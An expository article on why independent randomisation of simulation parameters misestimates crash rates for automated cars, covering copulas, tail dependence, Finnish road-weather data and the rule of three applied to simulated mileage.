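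The possible underestimate also grows with the number of conditions. If k conditions each have probability p, their joint probability can be as high as p, but independent sampling produces the combination with probability pᵏ. It can therefore underestimate the joint probability by a factor of up to 1/pᵏ⁻¹, which is one million for four conditions at 1% each.

More data on each parameter separately would not narrow these bounds, however precisely we knew the three figures of 1%. Narrowing them requires records of which parameter values occur together. For example, *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) fits joint distributions to roughly 18 million driving situations. It uses copulas, which are functions that join marginal distributions into a joint one.

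### When independent draws work well

Given enough runs, independent sampling reaches every combination within the ranges. A sampler with built-in correlations may miss some. If its designers wrongly assume that slow braking never occurs in fog, for example, it will never test the two together. This is an argument for drawing parameters independently when nobody knows how they depend on each other.

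The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that the sampler reproduces how often bad conditions occur, which most samplers aren't designed to do. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* covers 45 studies that explored scenarios whose parameters stay fixed during a run, and only nine of them used realistic distributions. The reviewers counted the rest as uniform, including those that did not mention a distribution. Some of the studies with real traffic data treated the parameters as independent, while others modelled their correlations.

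Uniform sampling produces bad values far more often than real traffic does. Suppose the sampler in the braking example draws each parameter uniformly between its normal and degraded values. Integrating over these ranges with the stopping-distance formula gives a crash probability of 0.95%, or about one run in 106. About 315 runs are enough for a 95% chance of at least one crash, so independent randomisation works well for someone who only wants to find this failure.

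Uniform sampling works here because the tester chose ranges that end close to the dangerous values. If the visibility range extends to 1,000 m instead of 150 m, only about one run in 1,900 ends in a crash. The car is the same in both cases, and neither figure is an estimate of how often it would crash on the road. Uniform sampling also becomes less efficient as a failure requires more conditions at once. If each parameter has to be in the worst tenth of its range, three parameters coincide in one run in 1,000 on average, and six in one run in a million.

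Independent draws can also produce the dangerous combination too often. Suppose the perception software is slowest in clear air, when its cameras show the most objects, and faster in fog. Long delays would then coincide with poor visibility less often in real driving than in independent draws. A search for failures would lose little beyond some time spent on rare cases, but an estimate of the crash rate would be too high.

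### Combinations that cannot occur

Independent draws also use up runs on physically impossible combinations, like the floating or overlapping cubes described earlier. According to Muratore and colleagues, most domain randomisation methods don't guarantee that these combinations are avoided. They knew of no research suggesting that impossible physics is useful, and it can make the simulation numerically unstable. One remedy they describe is to draw values on a transformed scale. For example, if the sampler draws the logarithm of a mass, the mass can never be negative. This enforces a limit on one parameter, but many physical limits relate two parameters.

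Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) ran into such a limit in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, when they trained a two-wheeled robot to ride mountain-bike trails. Dynamic friction, which acts during sliding, must not exceed static friction, which acts before it. By default, the training software Isaac Lab draws both coefficients independently, here from 0.5 to 1.2, and lowers the dynamic value to the static value if it is higher. Because the two ranges are identical, this happens in half of all draws and leaves those surfaces with equal static and dynamic friction.

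The researchers reversed the order, drawing the dynamic coefficient first and then the static one from the part of the range above it. In a plot of 1,000 samples, the new pairs covered the possible region more evenly. Discarding the impossible pairs would have made the coverage uniform, but the researchers decided against this because it would have lowered the average dynamic friction. With these ranges, the average would have been 0.73 instead of 0.85.

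The choice of procedure also changes how often the robot meets slippery ground. Two uncorrected independent draws would produce surfaces with both coefficients below 0.6 2% of the time. The default correction raises this to 14%, because it forces the dynamic value to be low whenever the static value is low. The researchers' method, which looks tidier in the plot, lowers it to about 1%. All three procedures use the same range for both coefficients. Only measurements on real trails could show which share is most realistic.

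The experiment does not show that the pile-up on the boundary harmed the robot. In simulation, the policies Jenelten and colleagues trained with and without randomisation performed about equally well, though those trained without it had slightly lower average speeds. But they evaluated the policies with randomisation off and friction at the middle of its range, so the comparison provides little evidence about slippery ground. On the real trail, slippery gravel was one of the hazards that often made the robot lose traction or take impacts it could not recover from.

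## Do poor grip, poor visibility and slow braking occur together on real roads?

In the braking example, a common cause such as a storm can make the crash a thousand times more frequent than independent draws predict. The size of this effect on real roads depends on how often poor grip, poor visibility and slow braking occur together. Weather is a reason to expect the first two together, but published counts of the combination are scarce. There is even less data on the braking delay of automated cars.

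### Grip and visibility

Snowfall worsens grip and visibility at once. Juga (2010) describes two such days in *Sea-effect snowfall*. On one of them, 8 February 2007, cold air crossing the open Gulf of Finland brought about 5 cm of snow to Helsinki. An optical sensor near the city centre showed friction falling to about 0.4, the degraded value in the braking example, with a low of 0.33. That day, 219 cars crashed in and around the city, compared with a winter average of 79 a day. Juga writes that the snow probably reduced visibility at times, but gives no visibility measurements.

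Over the whole winter, friction at Finnish stations fell as the layer of snow and ice on the road thickened, with a correlation of −0.77. The relation was loose and curved, but Juga found it was much tighter on roads colder than −5 °C, where salting no longer helps and even a thin layer can reduce grip substantially. The single whole-winter coefficient does not show this difference.

*European Sight Distances in perspective* (Hogema, Stuiver and colleagues, 2015), a study for European road authorities, describes how rain reduces grip. Water depth depends on rain intensity and road drainage, and deeper water lowers friction, especially at high speed and with worn tyres. In a German example, the water is 0.1 mm deep about 10% of the time and 1 mm deep about 0.3% of the time. Heavy rain also shortens the distance at which drivers and sensors can detect an obstacle, so deep water and poor visibility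 will often have the same cause.

Combining such figures from different studies is risky because the measured friction depends on the instrument. Hogema and colleagues report that about 10% of 8,687 stretches of German national road had a friction coefficient below 0.4 in a standard survey. But in braking tests on a road with a coefficient of 0.315, a car without anti-lock brakes decelerated at 4.5 m/s², which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.46 in the stopping-distance formula. The 10% therefore does not measure how often a car encounters the friction of 0.4 used in the braking example.

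*Road traffic incident risk assessment* (Innamaa, Norros and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to what a simulator needs. The researchers calculated how often drivers on Ring I, a road in the Helsinki area, met various conditions between 2008 and 2012. They weighted each five-minute period by the number of vehicles on the road, which is necessary for estimating the crash rate because bad weather causes no crashes when nobody is driving.

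A snowy or icy surface accounted for 4.0% of driving, and visibility below 2 km for about 3%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.12% of driving. The marginals alone allow any overlap from 0 to 3%, and the upper limit is 25 times the independent value. The weather and road data came from a single station at five-minute intervals, so the overlap should be countable, but Innamaa and colleagues tabulate each condition separately. Even that count would not be enough for the braking example, because the 2 km threshold is far above the example's degraded visibility of 100 m.

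Their figures do show that poor grip can outlast bad weather. Rain or snow fell during 16% of driving, while the road was wet or probably wet during 26%. So at least a tenth of all driving took place in dry weather on roads that were wet or probably wet. A simulator that pairs every wet road with rain would leave out this driving.

Existing instruments could probably supply the missing joint distribution. According to Juga, more than a hundred Finnish stations had the optical friction sensor by 2010. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) describes open Finnish data that include visibility. Some stations cap their visibility readings at 2 km, but that would not affect a search for visibility of 100 m.

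### Crash risk when conditions combine

Finnish researchers have also studied how dangerous the combinations are. In *Onnettomuusriskit eri keleillä Suomessa*, a presentation on crash risk in different road conditions, Malin, Norros and Innamaa (2017) divide each condition's share of accidents by its share of driving. A result of 2 means the condition is twice as common in accidents as in driving overall.

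| Condition | Relative crash risk |
|---|---|
| Friction of 0.15 to 0.3 on a cold road | 1.8 |
| Heavy snow or sleet | 1.2 |
| Both | 6.8 |
| Slushy road | 2.5 |
| Slushy road with heavy snow or sleet | 3.1 |

If the risks from low friction and heavy snow multiplied, the combined risk would be about 2.2. The measured value is 6.8, three times as high, as one would expect if each condition uses up part of a safety margin and the two together exhaust it. Heavy snow on a slippery road may also bring a third problem, such as very poor visibility. The extra danger does not appear in every combination, however. For slush, multiplying the risks gives 3.0, and the measured value is 3.1.

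These relative risks don't show how often the conditions occur together. Each is a ratio of two shares, so a combination can have a high relative risk but almost never occur. The presentation gives no risk at all for some combinations, including low friction with heavy rain. Its figures for dense fog also look unstable. For visibility below 100 m, the relative risk is 1.0 overall, but 2.3 on two-lane roads and 2.7 on motorways. A handful of crashes could probably change these figures a lot.

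*Accident risk of road and weather conditions on different road types* (2019) applies the same method to 10,646 accidents on 43 Finnish main roads. It measures exposure by the time vehicles spend in each condition, so slow driving in snow counts as longer exposure. The risk was highest in icy rain and on slippery or very slippery roads. These results again measure danger, and a simulator would still need the frequency of each combination.

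### Braking delay

The most relevant measurements of delay come from human drivers. In *Evaluating Relationships Between Perception-Reaction Times, Emergency Deceleration Rates, and Crash Outcomes*, Wood and Zhang (2017) analysed 2,971 crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,400 people in everyday driving. Reaction time and deceleration were only weakly correlated. In crashes, each extra second of reaction time was associated with 0.022 g less deceleration, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In near-crashes, it was associated with 0.006 g more, perhaps because drivers who reacted late avoided a crash only by braking harder.

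Road condition had a clear effect on deceleration but not on reaction time. In near-crashes, drivers decelerated at an average of 0.46 g on dry roads and 0.11 g on snow. Their average reaction times were 1.58 seconds on dry roads, 1.69 on wet ones and 1.81 on snow, but there were only 29 near-crashes on snow and the times varied widely. In crashes, however, drivers reacted faster on wet and snowy roads than on dry ones. These data therefore give no good reason to link slow human reactions to poor grip.

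Recordings of only crashes and near-crashes can't rule out a link either, because selecting those events can distort a correlation or create one. Suppose that slow reactions and slippery roads each occur in 10% of emergencies, independently, and that a recorder keeps only the emergencies with at least one of them. Every recorded emergency on a good road then involves a slow reaction, compared with 10% of those on slippery roads. An analyst would find a strong negative relationship that does not exist in the full set of emergencies.

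Snow affects an automated car's tyres in the same way, but human reaction times do not apply, because they reflect distraction and surprise. A machine's delay comes from its sensors, software and brakes, and bad weather could lengthen it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. According to the paper, water droplets weaken a sensor's signal, and filtering out rapid changes in the readings to avoid false alarms takes time.

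Rain could delay braking by making obstacles harder to detect. Suppose the software brakes once it has detected an obstacle in three camera frames, at ten frames per second. If it detects the obstacle in 95% of frames in clear air, it brakes after 0.32 seconds on average. If rain lowers the rate to 40%, it brakes after 0.75 seconds. These numbers are illustrative, and the link could also run the other way, as in the earlier example of software that is slowest in clear air. Developers could find out which way it runs by logging each module's delay along with the weather.

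### Joining marginals with a copula

A simulator also needs a way to represent dependence once someone has measured it. The usual tool is the *copula*, which carries all the dependence and leaves the marginal distributions as they are. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, guarantees that every joint distribution has one:

F(x₁, x₂, …) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂), …)

Here F is the probability that every parameter is at or below its given value, and F₁, F₂ and so on are the corresponding probabilities for each parameter alone. These single-parameter functions convert each value into a number u between 0 and 1. If visibility is 100 m or less in 1% of driving, a visibility of 100 m has u = 0.01. The copula C describes how the u values depend on each other, whether the original units were metres or seconds.

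For smooth distributions, the theorem can also be written with densities:

f = f₁ · f₂ · … · c(u₁, u₂, …)

The factors f₁, f₂ and so on are the marginal densities, and c corrects their product for dependence. Where c = 5, the combination occurs five times as often as it would under independent draws. Independent randomisation sets c = 1 everywhere. In the earlier storm example, c averages about 1,250 over the region where all three conditions are degraded.

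The formula lets engineers keep marginals they already trust and change only c. For a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, Werling and colleagues fit a marginal distribution to each of four parameters, convert every recorded value to its u, and fit a copula to the results. To generate a new case, a simulator draws a set of u values from the copula and converts each one back through its marginal. In their example, the correlation between how far the vehicle intrudes into the lane and its sideways offset is 0.24. They fit separate copulas for cars and trucks because the relationship may differ between them.

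### Why a correct correlation can miss joint extremes

Werling and colleagues use a *Gaussian copula*, which gives the parameters the same dependence structure as a multivariate normal distribution. It is easy to fit because it needs only one correlation for each pair of parameters, but it models joint extremes poorly.

*Tail dependence* is the tendency of parameters to take extreme values together. For two parameters X and Y, the tail-dependence coefficient is

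λ = the limit, as p → 0, of P(Y is in its worst p | X is in its worst p)

If λ is 0.25, then however extreme X becomes, Y is about equally extreme a quarter of the time. For a Gaussian copula, λ is 0 unless the correlation is 1. If X and Y are standard normal variables with correlation ρ, and X equals some large value t, then Y is centred on ρt with a spread that does not depend on t. To be as extreme as X, Y has to exceed its centre by (1 − ρ)t. This gap grows without limit as t increases, so the probability of crossing it falls to zero.

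A *t copula* behaves differently. It corresponds to drawing two correlated normal variables and then multiplying both by the same random factor. When the factor is large, both tend to be extreme, much as a storm can worsen friction and visibility together. The table gives the probability that Y is in its worst p when X is, with a correlation of 0.5 for both copulas and four degrees of freedom for the t copula:

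| p | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 2% | 26% |
| Limit (λ) | 0 | 0 | 25% |

At 5% the two copulas give fairly close probabilities, and an engineer with little data might not be able to tell them apart. At 0.01% their probabilities differ by a factor of eleven. The Gaussian copula's probability is still more than 200 times the one that assumes independence, so using it is a large improvement on drawing each parameter separately.

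The error can be far larger if the parameters are linked only at their extremes. Suppose the storm from the earlier example affects only the worst 1% of each parameter's values, and the exact values within the normal and degraded ranges are independent. Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the u values, is then only about 0.007 for each pair. (The 0.24 given earlier for this storm was based only on whether each parameter was normal or degraded.) A Gaussian copula with the correct rank correlations predicts that all three degradations occur together in about 1.2 encounters per million, but the true figure is about 1,250.

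Lotto, Nagler and Radic (2022) point out a further restriction in *Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving*. Gaussian and t copulas are symmetric, so large values can't depend on each other more strongly than small ones do. On roads there is no reason to expect this symmetry. A snowstorm may bring the worst grip and the worst visibility together, but exceptionally clear air need not come with exceptional grip. Other copulas allow dependence at one end only. One of those that Lotto and colleagues list is the Gumbel copula,

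C(u₁, u₂) = exp(−[(−ln u₁)^δ + (−ln u₂)^δ]^(1/δ))

whose coefficient at the upper end is λ = 2 − 2^(1/δ). It gives independence at δ = 1 and a λ of about 0.59 at δ = 2.

With more than two parameters, a single formula of this kind forces the same dependence on every pair. Lotto and colleagues therefore use *vine copulas*, which build the joint distribution from two-parameter copulas, each of which can have its own type and strength. They applied the method to drone recordings of traffic at a roundabout. For friction (1), rain intensity (2) and visibility (3), a vine could be

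f = f₁ · f₂ · f₃ · c₁₂ · c₂₃ · c₁₃|₂

The last factor describes any link between friction and visibility that remains once the rain intensity is known. If rain intensity explains the whole link, this factor is 1. The number of parameter pairs grows from 3 for three parameters to 190 for twenty.

### Eighteen million critical situations

Reichenbächer and colleagues, at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, compared joint models on much more data. Their records come from consenting customers' cars, which send a report when an assistance system detects a critical traffic situation. The researchers extracted two scenarios related to the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping.

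In the first scenario, the car follows another vehicle that makes an emergency stop. There were 13,613,530 such cases, each described by four parameters: the car's speed, the time gap, and the other vehicle's sideways offset and deceleration. In the second, a vehicle ahead suddenly decelerates. There were 4,111,855 of these cases, each described by five parameters: both vehicles' speeds, the distance between them, the maximum deceleration and how quickly the deceleration builds up.

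The simplest of the three models was a Gaussian copula. The second was a Gaussian mixture, which combines several bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre and correlations. The third, a Gaussian mixture copula, takes only the dependence from such a mixture and fits the marginals separately. Its copula used four distributions, and the researchers gave the plain mixture ten or twelve so that both models took about the same computing time.

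They scored the models by log-likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns more probability to the recorded cases, and by Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly how far one set of points must move to match another. A smaller Sinkhorn distance means the model's samples look more like the data.

| Model | Emergency stop: distance | Emergency stop: log-likelihood | Deceleration: distance | Deceleration: log-likelihood |
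|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | 0.511 | −7.17 | 11.8 | −12.03 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.542 | −6.86 | 1.65 | −9.37 |
| Gaussian mixture copula | 0.436 | −6.79 | 1.69 | −9.62 |

Whether a simple copula is good enough depends on the scenario. On the deceleration data, the Gaussian copula's distance is about seven times that of either mixture model. The difference in log-likelihood means that the plain mixture gives a typical recorded case about 14 times the probability density that the Gaussian copula does. On the emergency-stop data, the Gaussian copula beats the plain mixture on distance, though not on likelihood. It also took 41 seconds to fit, compared with more than 25 minutes for each of the others.

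The Gaussian copula's main problem here is that it models two parameters as rising together, or one as falling while the other rises, over their whole ranges. The recorded speeds and time gaps form several clusters. In the researchers' plots, the Gaussian copula blurs these clusters and produces too many cases where both values are high.

These scores mostly measure how well a model fits common cases, because the researchers calculated the distance on subsets of 100,000 cases, and a one-in-a-million combination would appear in about one such subset in ten. The better-scoring models also lack tail dependence in the strict sense, since a mixture of finitely many Gaussians has λ = 0 unless one of them has perfect correlation. But a mixture can include a small Gaussian centred where several parameters are bad, so it can represent something like a storm at any probability level for which the data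 contain enough cases.

The study is good evidence that driving parameters depend on each other in complicated ways, but it doesn't provide the numbers needed for the braking example. It leaves out road and weather parameters, which Reichenbächer and colleagues plan to add later. It also covers only critical situations, so the selection effects that can distort the SHRP2 correlations may affect these data too. The researchers argue that safety validation needs only the probabilities of critical scenarios, which could be rescaled by how often critical situations arise. That works if the records include every situation that could be critical for the system under test. But assistance systems in today's cars determined what was recorded, and an automated car with a longer braking delay may get into trouble in situations that were not recorded.

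### Does modelling the dependence always help?

de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) tested this with a much smaller dataset in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*. Their 63 hours of driving contained 1,150 cases of a leading vehicle decelerating and 289 of a vehicle cutting in. They warn that generated scenarios can match the real marginal distributions of speed and distance and still have completely wrong correlations.

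Their method starts with many numbers per scenario, including the leading vehicle's acceleration at 50 moments, and compresses them into a few new parameters that capture most of the variation. To choose how many to keep, the researchers measure how much the generated scenarios differ from real ones held back from the fitting, and add a penalty if the generated ones merely copy the training data. For the decelerating vehicle, four parameters scored best and explained 90% of the variation.

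The compression makes the new parameters uncorrelated, but modelling them jointly improved the score from 0.99 to 0.84, so they must depend on each other in ways that correlation does not measure. For the cut-ins, treating the parameters as independent scored slightly better (1.28 against 1.30), perhaps because 231 training cases are too few to learn a joint distribution well.

The choice of parameters mattered more than modelling the dependence between them, and a joint model can't make up for parameters that describe the situation badly. When de Gelder and colleagues described the decelerating vehicle with four conventional parameters and assumed a sine-shaped change of speed, the score rose to 2.65 with a joint model and 2.31 with an independent one.

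### Are joint extremes too rare to fit?

One could still object that there is too little data on the cases that matter. Heavy snowfall made up 0.05% of driving on Ring I. If traffic were spread evenly over the day and year, that would be about 22 hours in five years. Those hours might come from only a few snowfalls, and readings taken five minutes apart in the same snowfall are far from independent. If an engineer fits a copula to such data, its shape where several conditions are extreme at once depends mostly on the formula the engineer chose.

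One reply is to model the causes, which Werling and colleagues recommend where joint data are missing or too few. Their example is nearly the same as the braking one: rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and also lowers friction, so a model that treats rain and friction as independent could underestimate the risk. A causal model first draws the rain intensity, then friction and detection distance from separate distributions for that intensity. Engineers can measure each relationship separately, and moderate rain provides plenty of data. The model will still be wrong if it omits a cause that affects both friction and detection distance, such as wind-blown snow.

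Werling and colleagues give another example of how much such a model can depend on an independence assumption. Three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Assuming independent failures, Werling and colleagues estimate that the combined system fails about once in 90,000 encounters. Showing this directly would take roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure, so the assumption saves 99% of the testing. But if the failures overlapped as much as the sensors' estimated failure rates allow, the system would fail about once in 330 encounters. Heavy snow could plausibly disturb a camera, a lidar and a radar at the same time.

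Where measurements are missing, experts can estimate a range. In the storm example, suppose an expert can say only that each degradation has a 20% to 50% chance of occurring. The highest resulting joint probability is about 15 times the lowest, but even the lowest is about 80 times the value under independence. This estimate is too rough to certify a crash rate, but it is enough to reject independence if the expert is right about the storm.

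*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, offers a third way. It uses moderately extreme observations to estimate how a distribution behaves further out. With 10,000 independent observations, 100 fall in the worst 1% of the first parameter. The Gaussian copula in the table above predicts that the second parameter is equally bad in about 13 of them, and the t copula predicts 29, so an analyst could use the data to distinguish the two. Only ten observations fall in the worst 0.1%, and the predictions are 0.5 and 2.6. Beyond that point, the analyst has to assume that the pattern continues. The pattern may change, because wet roads can freeze and authorities may close a road in the worst weather. De Gelder and colleagues criticize earlier work that draws scenario parameters from extreme value distributions for assuming a distribution that may not fit.

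The braking example is also less extreme than the objection suggests. A friction coefficient of 0.4 is ordinary for a wet road, and only the combination with dense fog and a slow system need be rare. The joint probability splits into factors:

P(all three) = P(poor visibility) × P(low friction | poor visibility) × P(long delay | both)

Long station records can supply the first factor. For the other two, developers can send out instrumented cars whenever fog or heavy snow is forecast, instead of waiting for ordinary driving to produce the combination. If the delay is long in 20% of such conditions, 400 independent measurements would estimate that share with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The measurements would have to come from many spells of bad weather, because 400 readings from one foggy morning would mostly reflect the conditions that morning.

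## What do billions of simulated miles prove?

If a simulated car drives a billion miles without a crash, we can put a very low statistical upper limit on its crash rate. That limit applies only to the mix of conditions the simulator generated. The mix on any real road may be different, and few developers know how often poor grip, poor visibility and slow braking coincide.

### The rule of three

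Suppose a car has the same probability p of crashing in every mile, and the outcome of one mile has no effect on the others. The probability of driving N miles without a crash is then about e^(−Np), the formula that earlier gave the number of runs needed to see a crash of known probability. Here N is known and p is not, so the tester looks for the values of p that would make a clean record surprising. With 5% as the threshold,

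e^(−Np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

By the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no crashes in N independent miles can state with 95% confidence that the crash rate is at most 3/N per mile. For a million miles without a crash, the limit is 3 crashes per million miles. It rises to 4.7 per million if the car crashes once in a million miles, and to 6.3 if it crashes twice.

The 95% describes the method: a car with a crash rate above 3/N has less than a 5% chance of driving N miles without a crash. The probability that this particular car's crash rate is below 3/N is a different quantity, which also depends on what the tester knew about the car beforehand.

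### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known use of this calculation is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven by humans. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. Dividing 3 by the human rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving fleet then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

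The report also contains much larger figures, which answer harder questions:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion |
| The cars are better than humans, if their true rate is 20% lower (50% chance that the test succeeds) | 5 billion |
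| The same, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds | 11 billion |

Later papers have misreported these results. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) wrongly credits Kalra and Paddock with showing that about 11 billion miles are not necessary for 95% confidence. It also gives 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles as the upper limit on the death rate after 7.14 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives 42, which is a hundred times as high. The error moves the limit from far above the human death rate to below it.

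*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model used the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This objection applies only to the figures in the billions of miles, and Kalra and Paddock restrict the Gaussian approximation to cases with more than 30 expected failures. Their figure of 5 billion miles meets that condition, with about 43 expected deaths. Their figure of 275 million miles comes from the binomial distribution, which works for zero events.

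A better objection, from the website Driverless Future, is that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. Several people can die in one crash, so deaths are not independent events. Counting crashes raises the requirement slightly, to 291 million miles.

Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied to another mailing-list member's summary of RAND's result for crashes of all kinds. The one-line reply added that the result holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving. Cars on public roads meet this requirement at least roughly if they drive where and when people do. It is the most important requirement for simulation, because someone has to choose the range and frequency of conditions in a simulator.

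### A billion miles in the wrong mix

Let c(x) be the probability of a crash in a mile driven under conditions x. If the simulator produces those conditions in a share q(x) of its miles, and the road in a share p(x), then

simulated crash rate = Σ q(x) · c(x)

road crash rate = Σ p(x) · c(x)

The rule of three limits only the simulated rate.

In the braking example, independent draws degrade the delay, the friction and the visibility together in one mile in a million, so a billion simulated miles contain about 1,000 such miles. A crash also requires an obstacle in the car's path, so suppose that the car crashes once per 1,000 of these miles. (These numbers are illustrative, like the others in the example.) The campaign then produces one crash on average, with a 37% chance of producing none. If there are none, the tester calculates an upper limit of 3 crashes per billion miles, which is correct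 for the simulator because its true rate is 1 per billion.

On a road with the storms described earlier, all three degradations coincide in 0.125% of miles. The same car's crash rate there is 0.00125 × 0.001, or 1.25 per million miles, which is more than 400 times the limit. A fleet that drove a billion miles on such roads would crash about 1,250 times.

A tester can convert the simulator's crash limit into a limit for the road if they know how far the two mixes of conditions differ. If no combination of conditions is more than K times as common on the road as in the simulator, the road crash rate is at most K times the simulated one, and the limit becomes 3K/N. In the example K is 1,250, so a billion clean miles support a limit of 3.75 crashes per million miles on the road, compared with 3 per billion in the simulator. Finding K requires the joint distribution. If a combination occurs on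 the road but never in the simulator, no K is large enough, and the simulated miles set no limit on the road crash rate. For example, a CARLA script that turns on heavy rain without lowering the friction never tests heavy rain on a slippery road.

The mismatch can also make a clean record understate how safe a car is. Developers often simulate hard situations far more frequently than they occur on the road, and a car that handles those without crashing may have a crash rate on the road below 3/N. An outsider who knows only the mileage can't tell whether 3/N is too high or too low.

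### Fewer trials than miles

N in the rule of three is the number of independent trials. Suppose the billion miles consist of a million different one-mile scenes, each run 1,000 times with slightly different starting positions. If those small changes never affect whether the car crashes, the tester has only a million independent trials, and the limit is 3 per million miles instead of 3 per billion. If they sometimes do, the limit is between the two.

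Changes to the software cause a similar problem. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that software updates and changing environments can break the assumption of a constant failure rate, although that assumption may still be a useful approximation. If ten versions of the software share the billion miles equally, the latest has 100 million miles and a limit of 3 per 100 million. Miles driven by older versions are also evidence about the latest one if the versions are similar, but how much weight to give them is a matter of judgement.

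Developers also use simulated crashes to improve the software. When they rerun the same scenes after a fix, the car will probably pass, partly because they adjusted the software until it did. A clean record on those scenes is therefore weak evidence about new ones, and the rule of three applies only to newly sampled scenes.

### When the simulator gets the crash wrong

In the examples so far, the simulator has calculated every crash correctly. In the braking example, with a long delay and 100 m of visibility, the car stops in time if friction is at least 0.51. A simulator that gives the wet road a friction of 0.55 instead of 0.4 will never show this crash, even in a trillion miles. More miles reduce the sampling error but don't correct the friction value.

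According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, the company Waabi compares its vehicle's driving in paired simulated and real tests, and reports a realism score of 99.7%. That is good evidence about ordinary driving, but a simulator could get that score and still be wrong about every slippery road in fog. If the score were the share of miles on which simulation and reality agree, the other 0.3% would be a million times larger than a limit of 3 per billion.

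Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that is closer to what a safety claim requires. Their *risk estimation fidelity* measures how closely the outcomes of synthetic tests agree with those of real tests, so a simulator can't do well on it just by producing convincing images. It still requires real tests under the conditions in question. For the braking example, engineers could run these on a test track by wetting the surface and delaying the brake command.

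### Sifakis's objection to mileage

Joseph Sifakis writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) that simulated mileage indicates exposure but has "little value as evidence of safety on its own". Sifakis also co-wrote the study in which driving systems passed hard tests and failed easier ones. He wants developers to explain how simulated miles correspond to real driving and which situations they covered. He also thinks developers should select scenarios using statistics from real traffic, and add severe hazards that are too rare to appear often in that data.

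Sifakis was blunter in an October interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"), 肖 (Xiao, 2026) asked him about a claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, which the article attributes to American industry without naming a company. He dismissed the claim as technically meaningless and said that without coverage criteria there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. Sifakis has a stake in the industry himself. In June he became chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Cao Cao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030.

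The 10 billion miles in the claim would be enough if they were representative. Sifakis gives about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour as the standard for safety-critical systems. At 25 miles per hour, 10 billion miles take 400 million hours. If no failures occur in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which meets the standard.

The number of possible scenarios does not appear in the rule of three, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll hardly depends on the size of the country. Sifakis therefore goes too far when he argues that random testing cannot provide sufficient evidence because the number of scenarios is enormous, perhaps infinite. Random testing would work if the simulator drew combinations of conditions as often as they occur on the road and calculated their outcomes correctly. He is right that a mileage figure gives no evidence of either.

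The clean record is a reason for doubt. The American robotaxi company Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on real roads, whoever was at fault. At that rate, 10 billion miles would include about 6,700 injury crashes. If simulated cars drove that far without any accident, either the claim covers only crashes that the automated car caused, or the simulated human drivers make too few mistakes.

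### What Waymo uses simulation for

Waymo describes simulation as one of three pillars of its approach to "demonstrably safe AI". Its new simulator, the Waymo World Model, builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive 3D environments, and produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather, the time of day or the road layout, sometimes by typing an instruction. Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a flooded cul-de-sac, a tornado and an elephant. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, the simulator can show events that Waymo's cars have never recorded.

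Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports tens of billions of simulated miles, which it says are needed because nobody can find every rare event on the road. It also argues for closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic responds to the car. In a replayed recording, a driver who cut in will do so again in the same way, no matter how early the car brakes.

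These are good reasons to use simulation for training and for finding failures, neither of which requires conditions to occur as often as they do on real roads. But the braking example needs more than a realistic picture. The simulated tyres must also lose grip on the wet road, and the simulated software must take as long to react as the real software. Waymo mainly describes what the sensors perceive.

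Estimating the crash rate also requires knowing how often driving conditions occur, which a generative model does not supply. The model may have learned from videos what a flooded street looks like, but people film floods because they are unusual, so the number of videos is a poor guide to how often streets flood.

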